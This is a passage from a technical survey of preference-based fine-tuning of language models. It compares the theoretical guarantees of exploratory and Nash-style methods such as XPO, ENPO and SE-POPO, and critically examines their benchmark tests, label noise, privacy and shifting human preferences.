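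Huang and colleagues also extended χPO, their pessimistic version of DPO, to general preferences. Iterative χPO first fits a preference function to the logged preferences by least squares. It then repeatedly scores responses by their predicted win rate against the current policy and fits a new policy to the differences in score. A combined χ² and KL penalty keeps each policy near π_ref, and a second penalty keeps it near the previous policy. The final policy is an even mixture of all the policies. Each step is ordinary supervised learning, whereas the pessimistic method of Ye and colleagues needs a confidence set and a max–min search.

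The guarantee requires the class of preference functions to contain the true one and Π to contain every exact update. For any limit C on the χ² divergence from π_ref, the duality gap is at most of order

u(C) + C · log(|Π| · N/δ)/√n,

plus a term that shrinks with the number of unlabelled responses. Here u(C) is the advantage of the strongest opponent in Π over the strongest one within the limit. The method therefore works if some nearly strongest opponent of the learned policy lies close to π_ref. This local condition is weaker than covering every policy but stronger than covering π⋆. When u(C) is zero, the bound gives order C²/ε² labels, though Huang and colleagues write C/ε² in their discussion.

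In the earlier problem with K responses, χPO needed few labels because π_ref produced the best response half the time. Without a reward function, any of the other K − 1 responses might beat it, and the learner has to rule out each one from the log. A simpler coverage coefficient in the same theorem multiplies the density ratio of π⋆ by that of the opponent. For K = 1,000, this coefficient is 3,996, compared with a single-policy concentrability of 2. Logged preferences therefore lose their main advantage over XPO.

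### Exploration in iterative Nash methods

Developers usually avoid solving for an equilibrium and instead improve a policy step by step. Iterative Nash Preference Optimization (INPO) draws pairs from its current policy π_t, has them labelled, and fits a squared loss whose ideal minimiser is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · e^(η·P(y ≻ π_t)),

where η is the step size. This update, a form of mirror descent, makes responses that beat the current policy more likely while pulling the policy back towards π_ref. If the policy stops changing, it satisfies the formula for π⋆.

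Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that INPO can fail for the same reason as online DPO. In their example, A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C tie, which no reward can explain. The reference policy writes A and C with probability e^(−1/(4β)) each and otherwise writes B. Until A or C appears, the labels carry no information and the learner can stay at π_ref. At β = 0.01, there is at least a 90% probability that this lasts for 1.8 billion pairs. An opponent that always writes A gets a payoff of about 3/4 against π_ref, even after its KL penalty.

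XPO's remedy doesn't transfer to games. XPO favours hypotheses under which the best policy would achieve a high value, but in a symmetric game the value is 1/2 under every candidate preference function, so optimism about the value can't distinguish between hypotheses.

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), the method Nan and colleagues propose, adds two mechanisms to INPO:

- **A term that rewards likelihood on the learner's own recent responses.** It keeps the new policy close to the previous one, which stabilises the mirror-descent update. XPO's exploration term has the opposite sign and uses responses from π_ref.
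- **An adversarial explorer.** After each update the learner looks for a sampling policy on whose responses π_t and some other policy in Π disagree strongly, relative to their disagreement on pairs already collected. One response of each new pair comes from this explorer.

The learner needs the explorer because the shortfall depends on the strongest opponent, which the learner can't predict. Data on the pairs it has seen may give no information about that opponent, so the explorer searches for the least-tested one.

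The theorem assumes that Π is finite and contains π_ref, π⋆ and the exact update of every policy in Π that isn't already very close to π⋆. For any two policies in Π, the logarithm of their density ratio must be at most V/β. For small β, the regret is then of order

(V/β²) · log(|Π|T/δ) · √(S·T),

where S is a version of the Sequential Extrapolation Coefficient from XPO's analysis. There is no explicit factor exponential in 1/β. In XPO, coverability controls this coefficient because the second response comes from a fixed policy. Here both responses come from changing policies, and the same argument applied to pairs gives roughly C_cov² instead of C_cov.

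Avoiding the exponential takes many labels. In round t the learner compares all t(t + 1) stored responses with t new ones from its current policy, which takes about t³ labels, so a run of 100 rounds uses about 26 million. Over T rounds, the average shortfall shrinks like 1/√T and the total number of labels grows like T⁴/4. The labels needed to reach an average shortfall of ε therefore grow like 1/ε⁸, and halving ε multiplies them by 256. The number of rounds also grows like 1/β⁴, so the label count contains a factor of 1/β¹⁶. This factor is larger than e^(1/(4β)) for ordinary values of β and becomes smaller only when β is below about 0.003. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to minimise the batch sizes.

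A second algorithm, BENPO, gives up ENPO's simplicity for a faster rate. Like the method of Ye and colleagues, it fits a preference function from a class of N candidates and needs an oracle that solves the resulting game. It also computes best responses and searches for the most uncertain response to each prompt, where Ye and colleagues search for an uncertain policy. The sum of duality gaps over T rounds is at most of order

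E · log(TN/δ)/β,

so about E · log(N)/(βε) rounds suffice, up to logarithms of T. Nan and colleagues leave open whether a learner can reach logarithmic regret without an oracle for the game.

### Bilinear preferences

Lee and colleagues obtain a similar rate by assuming a specific form for the preferences:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ( φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′) ),

where φ(y) is a vector of d known features and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. Two features are enough for the cycle. Place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle of radius 1 and let Θ have the rows (0, s) and (−s, 0). The score between neighbours is then s · sin 120°, and s = 0.8 gives each win rate of two-thirds. A linear reward is also a special case, after adding a feature that equals 1 for every response.

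Their proof shows why the quadratic effect of estimation errors survives without a reward. Let π̂ be the equilibrium for an estimate of Θ, let X be its true shortfall, and let e be the typical size of the estimation error along the features of π̂. The average error in predicted win rates is zero when π̂ plays against itself, because any policy beats itself half the time. Against its strongest opponent the error is therefore at most of order e · D + e², where D is the distance between the two policies. The KL penalty also makes distant opponents expensive, so D is at most √(2X/β). Together these give

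X ≤ order of e · √(X/β) + e²,

which forces X to be at most of order e²/β when β is small. With e = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the explicit bound is about 0.004. The only property of the KL penalty that the argument uses is its strong convexity.

The greedy learner of Lee and colleagues explores without adding a bonus. It draws its first response from the estimated equilibrium and its second from a separate policy that covers every direction in feature space. C_min is the smallest variance-like quantity this policy achieves in any direction, and is at most 1/d. The regret bound of order d⁴(log T)²/(β · C_min) is therefore at least of order d⁵(log T)²/β. BENPO needs no covering policy, but must search for uncertain responses itself.

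This greedy bound contains no factor exponential in 1/β, because the coverage assumption replaces that factor. Nan and colleagues say the bound still contains it, but their description fits the general-preference result in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* instead. Lee and colleagues give that result's factor as e^(9/β), which is about 8,100 at β = 1 and 10³⁹ at β = 0.1.

When d is large and Θ has low rank 2r, Lee and colleagues instead use an algorithm that explores for a fixed period and then commits to one policy. Its regret is of order √(rT/β)/C_min². The dimension doesn't appear explicitly, but C_min ≤ 1/d, so 1/C_min² is at least d².

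### Carrying results over from rewards

Uncertainty-guided exploration and the faster rate under a KL penalty both carry over to games, but XPO's optimism does not, nor do guarantees based on single-policy coverage. The remaining online methods differ mainly in what the learner must compute.

| Method | Main assumption | Computation besides fitting | Guarantee, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
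| Ye and colleagues | Class of N preference functions contains the true one | Equilibrium; most uncertain opponent | E² · log(N)/ε² labels |
| ENPO | Π contains π⋆ and the exact updates | Search for an explorer | Regret V · √(S·T)/β², with about t³ labels in round t |
| BENPO | Class of N preference functions contains the true one | Equilibrium; best responses; most uncertain response | Regret E · log(N)/β |
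| Greedy, Lee and colleagues | Bilinear preferences; a policy that covers all features | Equilibrium | Regret d⁴/(β · C_min) |

A game guarantee is also useful when a reward does exist. Ignore the KL terms, and suppose that no opponent beats π more than a share 1/2 + ε of the time. One possible opponent always writes the highest-reward response, which beats a response that trails it by g with probability σ(g). Since σ is concave above zero, σ(g) − 1/2 is at least g · (σ(R_max) − 1/2)/R_max. Averaging over the responses of π shows that its expected reward falls short by at most

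ε · R_max/(σ(R_max) − 1/2).

This is 9.4ε for a reward range of 4.6 and 20ε for a range of 10, so converting win rates to rewards multiplies ε by a factor that grows only linearly with R_max. SE-POPO needed several stages for a similar conversion because it measured win rates against a fixed policy instead of the strongest opponent. However, for linear rewards of size at most B, Ye and colleagues' bound on the uncertainty still contains the factor 1 + e^B.

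## Tests on language models and assumptions that training does not meet

The theorems concern how many labels a learner needs to come within ε of the best policy, but tests on language models have mostly compared methods' scores on a chat benchmark after a fixed amount of training. Most of these tests use Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, and three rounds of training. The 2024 results are now dated, though researchers were still using the same model for such tests in 2026.

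### XPO and SE-POPO against iterative DPO

Xie and colleagues tested XPO for their May 2024 preprint. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B trained only on written examples, and they set β to 0.1. In each round the model answered about 20,000 new prompts twice, and a preference model chose the better answer. Iterative DPO used the same procedure without the exploration term.

Xie and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 as their main benchmark, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. XPO trailed iterative DPO by 1.1 points after the first round, led by 1.0 after the second, and finished at 29.35 against 27.33. They warn that changing the random seed can shift such a score by 3 to 4 points. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, each method needs about eight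 runs for a true lead of 2 points to be twice its standard error.

The test also departed from the theorem by sampling both responses from the current policy, instead of drawing one from π_ref, and by reducing the exploration weight to zero in the third round. The zero weight is reasonable because optimism helps only by improving later data, and no data came after round three. The more exploratory policies of the first two rounds may have supplied better data for the third, which would explain why the lead grew in that round, but chance would explain it equally well.

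An apparent benefit of exploration on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not recur in a later comparison. In the first, iterative DPO fell from 77.8% after one round to 72.9% after three, while XPO ended at 76.0%. In 2025, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* compared the two methods again with a different labeller, and added SE-POPO. Iterative DPO finished at 77.6% and XPO at 78.2%.

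| After three rounds, 2025 test | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 36.10 | 38.23 | 40.12 |
| Win rate on held-out prompts, judged by the training labeller | 72.37 | 73.01 | 73.33 |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, judged by the training labeller | 91.30 | 91.80 | 92.42 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval, in characters | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

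SE-POPO leads on all three quality measures. Its lead over iterative DPO is 4.0 points on AlpacaEval but only about 1 point when the training labeller is also the judge. The paper argues that the same labeller should do both jobs, and that benchmarks with a different judge are weak evidence about an alignment algorithm. The theorems also measure a policy by the reward behind its training labels, so the test with the same labeller is the closest to the theory, and the three methods are nearly tied on it.

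Another problem with the AlpacaEval lead is that the experimenters chose each exploration weight from five candidates by its AlpacaEval performance, then reported results on AlpacaEval. Even if the weight made no difference, the best of five noisy scores would on average lie 1.2 standard deviations above their mean. Iterative DPO has no such weight to tune. The weight they chose for XPO was also a hundred times the one Xie and colleagues used.

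XPO and SE-POPO write answers about 4% longer than iterative DPO does. Both exploration terms lower the probability of responses already in the data, and a longer response tends to have a lower probability because more token probabilities are multiplied together. The full SE-POPO bonus includes a term that should counteract this, but the experimenters found it too slow to compute and tested a version without it.

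The test also used simpler stages than the theorem, in which SE-POPO keeps one comparison policy for many updates before replacing it. In the test, both responses came from the current policy, and each stage was a single update, after which the latest policy replaced π_ref.

### A test of the second response

The 2025 paper also tested where the second response should come from, using iterative DPO without any bonus. After three rounds, the model beat its starting point 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% of the time when one came from the initial model.

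The table's two average rewards for round three appear to be swapped. It gives −2.63 for two responses from the current policy and −0.02 for the mixed pair, but the text describes the mixed pair as the one that stopped improving. The paper's main results also list −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy. Exchanging the two entries would make the table consistent with the text and the main results. The reward would then rise from −3.35 to −0.02 with two responses from the current policy, and only from −4.09 to −2.63 with the mixed pair.

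On this reading, the result supports the argument that a strong policy learns little from comparisons with weak responses. It also counts against XPO's sampling rule, which draws the second response from π_ref. The rule protects against one kind of failure in the worst case, but here it seems to have slowed learning on ordinary prompts.

### Separating new text from new labels

HyPO, the variant of DPO with a KL penalty on newly generated text, uses no new labels, so its tests show the effect of new text alone. On TL;DR, a task of summarising forum posts, it raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42.2% to 46.4% and that of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5%. With three seeds for each method, the first gain is about twice its standard error and the second is more than five times its standard error. In the smaller model, the KL divergence from π_ref fell from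 44.9 to 27.1, as the penalty is meant to ensure.

Kim and colleagues compared on-policy DPO with DPO on fixed data, also on TL;DR. The on-policy model generated and labelled two new summaries per prompt in each of five rounds. The fixed-data model made five passes over the pairs from the first round. On average over five runs, the on-policy model improved rapidly, while the fixed-data model levelled off early and then got worse.

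Both learners in this comparison received the same amount of training, but by the end the on-policy learner had received five times as many labels. Under the usual statistical rate, the extra labels would cut the squared error to a fifth even if coverage never improved. To isolate the effect of better coverage, the comparison would have to give the fixed-data learner five different labelled pairs per prompt, all from the initial model.

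With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Kim and colleagues' on-policy DPO scored 39.83, 43.16 and 45.44 on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark after three successive rounds, while three passes of off-policy DPO scored 41.26. A related method that learns from the reward model's estimated win probabilities instead of from wins and losses scored 43.99 on-policy and 36.45 off-policy, so fresh text seems to help even when the labels contain no random noise.

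Some of the usual advantage of iterative training comes from using a separate preference model. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) gave offline and iterative DPO the same logged labels, with no further labels from the original labeller. The iterative version fitted a separate preference model to the log and used it to label new text. Iterative DPO still performed better. The preference model also judged generated responses more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward, although both started from the same checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy offline on the win probabilities from such a model. This policy performed about as well as iterative DPO and needed about 42% less training time.

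If iterative DPO outperforms offline DPO, the result shows that new labels are more informative than old ones only if the experimenter held the reward model and the number of labels constant.

### The practical version of ENPO

Nan and colleagues' test is the most careful of the group because they ran three seeds of every configuration and reported costs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts per round and compared INPO with DENPO, a practical version of ENPO. The best DENPO setting scored 47.93 on AlpacaEval 2 with a GPT-4 Turbo judge, against 45.81 for the best INPO setting and 40.75 for XPO. The lead over INPO is a little more than twice its standard error.

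DENPO's advantage over INPO depends on the step size. At the default setting, DENPO scored 44.29, below INPO's score. With steps eight times as large, INPO fell to 26.77, worse than the untrained model's 28.61, while DENPO reached its best result. This suggests that DENPO's main benefit is stability. DENPO adds a stabilising term and an explorer, so the comparison with INPO does not separate their effects.

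The explorer is also quite different from the one in the theorem. ENPO's explorer selects responses on which the data leave most room for disagreement. DENPO trains its explorer to favour responses whose probability rose most in the last update, using a loss that doesn't measure uncertainty. If the penalty for moving away from the previous policy is weak enough, this explorer continues the last update in the same direction.

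Nan and colleagues also compare quality with the number of preference queries, which comes closest to measuring label efficiency. DENPO scored 46.92 after two rounds and 320,000 queries, while INPO needed three rounds and 600,000 queries to reach 45.81. This compares only one point on each method's curve, and the query schedule has little in common with the one in ENPO's theorem, which would use about 50 labels in the first three rounds and then increase the batch size steadily.

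### What a sample-complexity test would need

Scores from different papers cannot be combined into a curve. All five tests in the table below include a score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as Meta released it, and that score varies by nearly 10 points across the tests. Differences in judges or generation settings are a likely cause.

| Test (AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct as released | Model at the start of training | Iterative DPO | XPO | Method of main interest |
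|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, 2024 | 32.58 | 9.08 | 27.33 | 29.35 | XPO |
| HyPO, 2024 | 26.0 | 26.0 | – | – | HyPO, 30.7 (offline DPO, 28.4) |
| SE-POPO, 2025 | 22.92 | 10.20 | 36.10 | 38.23 | SE-POPO, 40.12 |
| On-policy DPO, 2026 | 31.97 | 31.97 | 45.44 | – | On-policy DPO (off-policy, 41.26) |
| DENPO, 2026 | 28.61 | 28.61 | – | 40.75 | DENPO, 47.93 |

None of these tests measures how the error falls as labels accumulate or reports how often π_ref produces the best responses. The central claim about exploration concerns good responses that π_ref almost never generates. If few of the benchmark prompts have such responses, passive and optimistic methods should perform about equally well, and a tie would not be evidence for or against the theorem.

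A direct test would use a reward model as the true reward and draw each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. It would train every method at several label budgets, for example eight that double from 1,000 to 128,000, with several seeds at each. It would measure J_β, which one can estimate from samples because both the reward and the probability ratio are computable.

The optimum, β log Z, is hard to estimate because rare responses with high rewards can dominate Z. Restricting each prompt to a fixed set of 1,000 responses solves this, since Z is then a sum of 1,000 terms. The 1/ε² rate applies if the error halves whenever the number of labels quadruples, and the faster rate under a fixed KL penalty applies if the error falls to a quarter.

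The experimenter would also have to control how rare the good response is, for example by training π_ref to produce it with probability 1/100, 1/10,000 or 1/1,000,000. Online DPO should then need about 50, 5,000 or 500,000 pairs on a single prompt to sample it, while XPO's bound does not grow. The model must also be unable to infer the good behaviour from other prompts, or it will need fewer pairs than the theory predicts.

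Three methods, three levels of rarity, eight budgets and five seeds make 360 runs. XPO's three rounds took 38 GPU-hours in the test by Nan and colleagues. If each run takes as long, the total is about 14,000 GPU-hours, which is expensive for a university group but affordable for a large laboratory.

### Realizability and the size of the class

Ordinary training violates most of the theorems' assumptions, so even a well-designed test would leave a gap between the theorems and ordinary training. One such assumption is realizability, which requires that some setting of the language model's weights gives π⋆ exactly. No one can check whether such a setting exists, and training that stops after one or two passes would probably not find it anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that the predictions of the policy and the reward model did not always agree, as they would if both could express the same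 rewards and training were exact.

A small violation can cause a large error in reward. Suppose the best policy in Π predicts win rates with a typical error of one percentage point. If the reward range is 1, converting this to an error in reward multiplies it by up to about 5. If the new policy's coverage coefficient is 100, the change of distribution can multiply it by another 10. The error can then reach about 0.5, half the reward range, and more labels don't reduce it.

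The policy class Π is also far too large for the bounds as stated. For an eight-billion-parameter model, log|Π| can reach about 89 billion. The XPO test used about 60,000 labels, so the bound on the squared error of predicted win probabilities, 2 log|Π|/n, would be about 3 million, although this error can never exceed 1. Bounds for linear rewards avoid the problem by fixing d features in advance, but fine-tuning changes the features.

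### Coverage in real models

The KL divergences measured in the HyPO test give lower bounds on concentrability, the measure of coverage. By Jensen's inequality, the average ratio of π to π_ref under π is at least e^(KL(π ‖ π_ref)). The smaller DPO model had a divergence of 44.9, so its concentrability was at least 3 × 10¹⁹. HyPO's divergence of 27.1 implies a value of at least about 6 × 10¹¹. If the number of labels needed to guarantee matching these policies were proportional to concentrability, no one could collect enough, yet ordinary preference data were enough to train them. Density ratios therefore miss most of what makes such training possible. Similarities between responses are a natural explanation, but no one has shown that they are strong enough in a real model to give a useful bound.

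None of the tests measures coverability, which XPO's guarantee depends on. One can estimate it for a small set of k trained checkpoints by sampling responses, each from a checkpoint chosen at random. For each response, one divides the highest probability that any checkpoint gives it by the average probability across all k. The mean of these ratios estimates the set's coverability, which lies between 1, when all checkpoints have the same distribution over responses, and k, when no two can produce the same response.

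Two checkpoints with a divergence of 27 or more probably have a coverability close to 2, because their typical responses hardly overlap. This is only a lower bound for the whole class Π. If Π contains a million policies that differ this much from one another, its coverability is close to a million. Measuring coverability on a growing set of checkpoints would show whether it levels off.

### Three batches instead of many rounds

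XPO's guarantee is weak when training uses three large batches, even in the batched version of the theorem, because one error term is of order V_max · C_cov/T for T updates. With T = 3, V_max = 1 and C_cov = 2, that term is about 0.67 regardless of batch size.

An optimistic learner tests a new guess only after an update. Its first batch comes from π_ref, so three batches allow two rounds of optimistic guesses. Two rounds are enough when a prompt has one unfamiliar response worth trying. They achieve very little when there are a thousand such responses and nothing learned about one applies to the others.

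Methods for linear rewards face the same limit. The exploratory method of Xiong and colleagues needs about d log T rounds, or more than 4,096 for a model with 4,096 features. The theorem of Kim and colleagues fits practice better because it allows a few large batches, but its constants make those batches impossibly large. Their two-round method with a designed sample would match a developer's schedule almost exactly, but their experiments do not include it.

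### Labels from models

Reward or preference models supplied the training labels in all the online tests above. This is cheap and repeatable, but such labels can differ from the Bradley–Terry model. Kim and colleagues label each summary pair from its reward scores. If the summary with the higher score always wins, the labels contain no randomness, and no finite reward gap fits them best. DPO then keeps widening the gap until training stops, so the learning rate and the number of passes determine how far the policy moves from π_ref, whereas in the theory β does.

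A labeller can also be consistently wrong. Suppose π_ref writes a concise and a padded answer equally often, and the padded one is truly worse by 0.2. The labeller overrates padding by 0.5, and so rates the padded answer as better by 0.3. At β = 0.1, the best policy for the true reward writes the padded answer 12% of the time, but the policy that fits the labels writes it 95% of the time. More labels bring the learner closer to 95%. Near-optimality in every theorem is relative to the reward behind the labels, so an efficient learner also needs few labels to learn a systematic labelling error.

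Exploration can worsen the effect of labeller errors, because a learner that searches more widely is more likely to find the responses its labeller overrates most. Suppose all responses are equally good and the labeller's errors follow a normal distribution. The response that looks best among 10 is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the one that looks best among a million by about 4.9. Passive learners avoid some of these errors because they never come across the misjudged responses.

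### Noisy and private labels

Random labelling mistakes are less harmful than systematic ones because more labels can average them out. If each label is reversed with probability f, a true win rate P appears as f + (1 − 2f)P. Differences between win rates are therefore multiplied by 1 − 2f, and the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels to compare nearly tied responses. This is 2.8 times as many when f is 0.2 and 25 times as many when f is 0.4.

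This noise can be deliberate, to protect privacy. In randomised response, a standard technique, each person reports their true preference with probability e^s/(1 + e^s) and the opposite otherwise. A smaller s gives stronger privacy because each report reveals less about the person. The number of labels needed rises about 4.7-fold at s = 1 and 400-fold at s = 0.1.

Label noise removes much more information when one response is far better than the other. The weaker response's rare wins reveal the size of the gap, and reversed labels outnumber these wins when the gap is large. At f = 0.05, noise removes about a fifth of a label's information if the responses are tied, but it makes the label 7 times less informative at a reward gap of 4.6 and about 1,300 times less informative at a gap of 10. For large gaps, the number of labels needed to measure the gap grows like e^(2·gap) instead of e^gap.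 Choosing comparison responses of similar quality, as SE-POPO does in theory, is therefore even more useful with noisy labellers.

If the label-flip rate f is known, replacing σ(z) in the DPO loss with f + (1 − 2f)σ(z) can recover the right rewards. Ignoring the noise compresses them. With f = 0.1, no observed win rate exceeds 90%, so the fitted reward gap between two responses never exceeds 2.2, however large the true gap. Deliberate corruption is harder to correct. If the better response truly wins 55% of the time, replacing a tenth of the labels with votes for the other response reverses the majority, and collecting more labels under the same conditions strengthens the apparent evidence for the wrong response.

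### People who disagree or change their minds

Developers usually pool labels from many people, and pooled labels need not follow the Bradley–Terry model even if each person's labels do. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A by a reward of 1 and 30% prefer B by a reward of 5. On average, B is better by 0.8. But each person gets only one vote per comparison, however strongly they feel, so A wins 51.4% of the time. The fitted reward therefore puts A slightly ahead, and at β = 0.1 a policy that initially produced A and B equally often learns to produce A 63% of the time. Even unlimited labels would not change this, because they do not record how strongly the minority prefers B.

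Preferences can also change during training. Suppose a learner estimates one reward gap by averaging its last n labels. For nearly tied responses, the random error is about 2/√n. If the true gap drifts steadily by 0.1 every 10,000 labels, the estimate also lags behind it by 0.000005n. The sum of the two errors is smallest at about 3,400 labels, where it is about 0.05. Averaging over more labels than that increases the total error, because the older labels reflect outdated preferences.

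XPO keeps every label and weights them all equally, so its estimates would fall further and further behind if preferences drifted steadily. The on-policy DPO of Kim and colleagues fits only the latest batch, which lets it follow changing preferences but discards useful information when preferences are stable.
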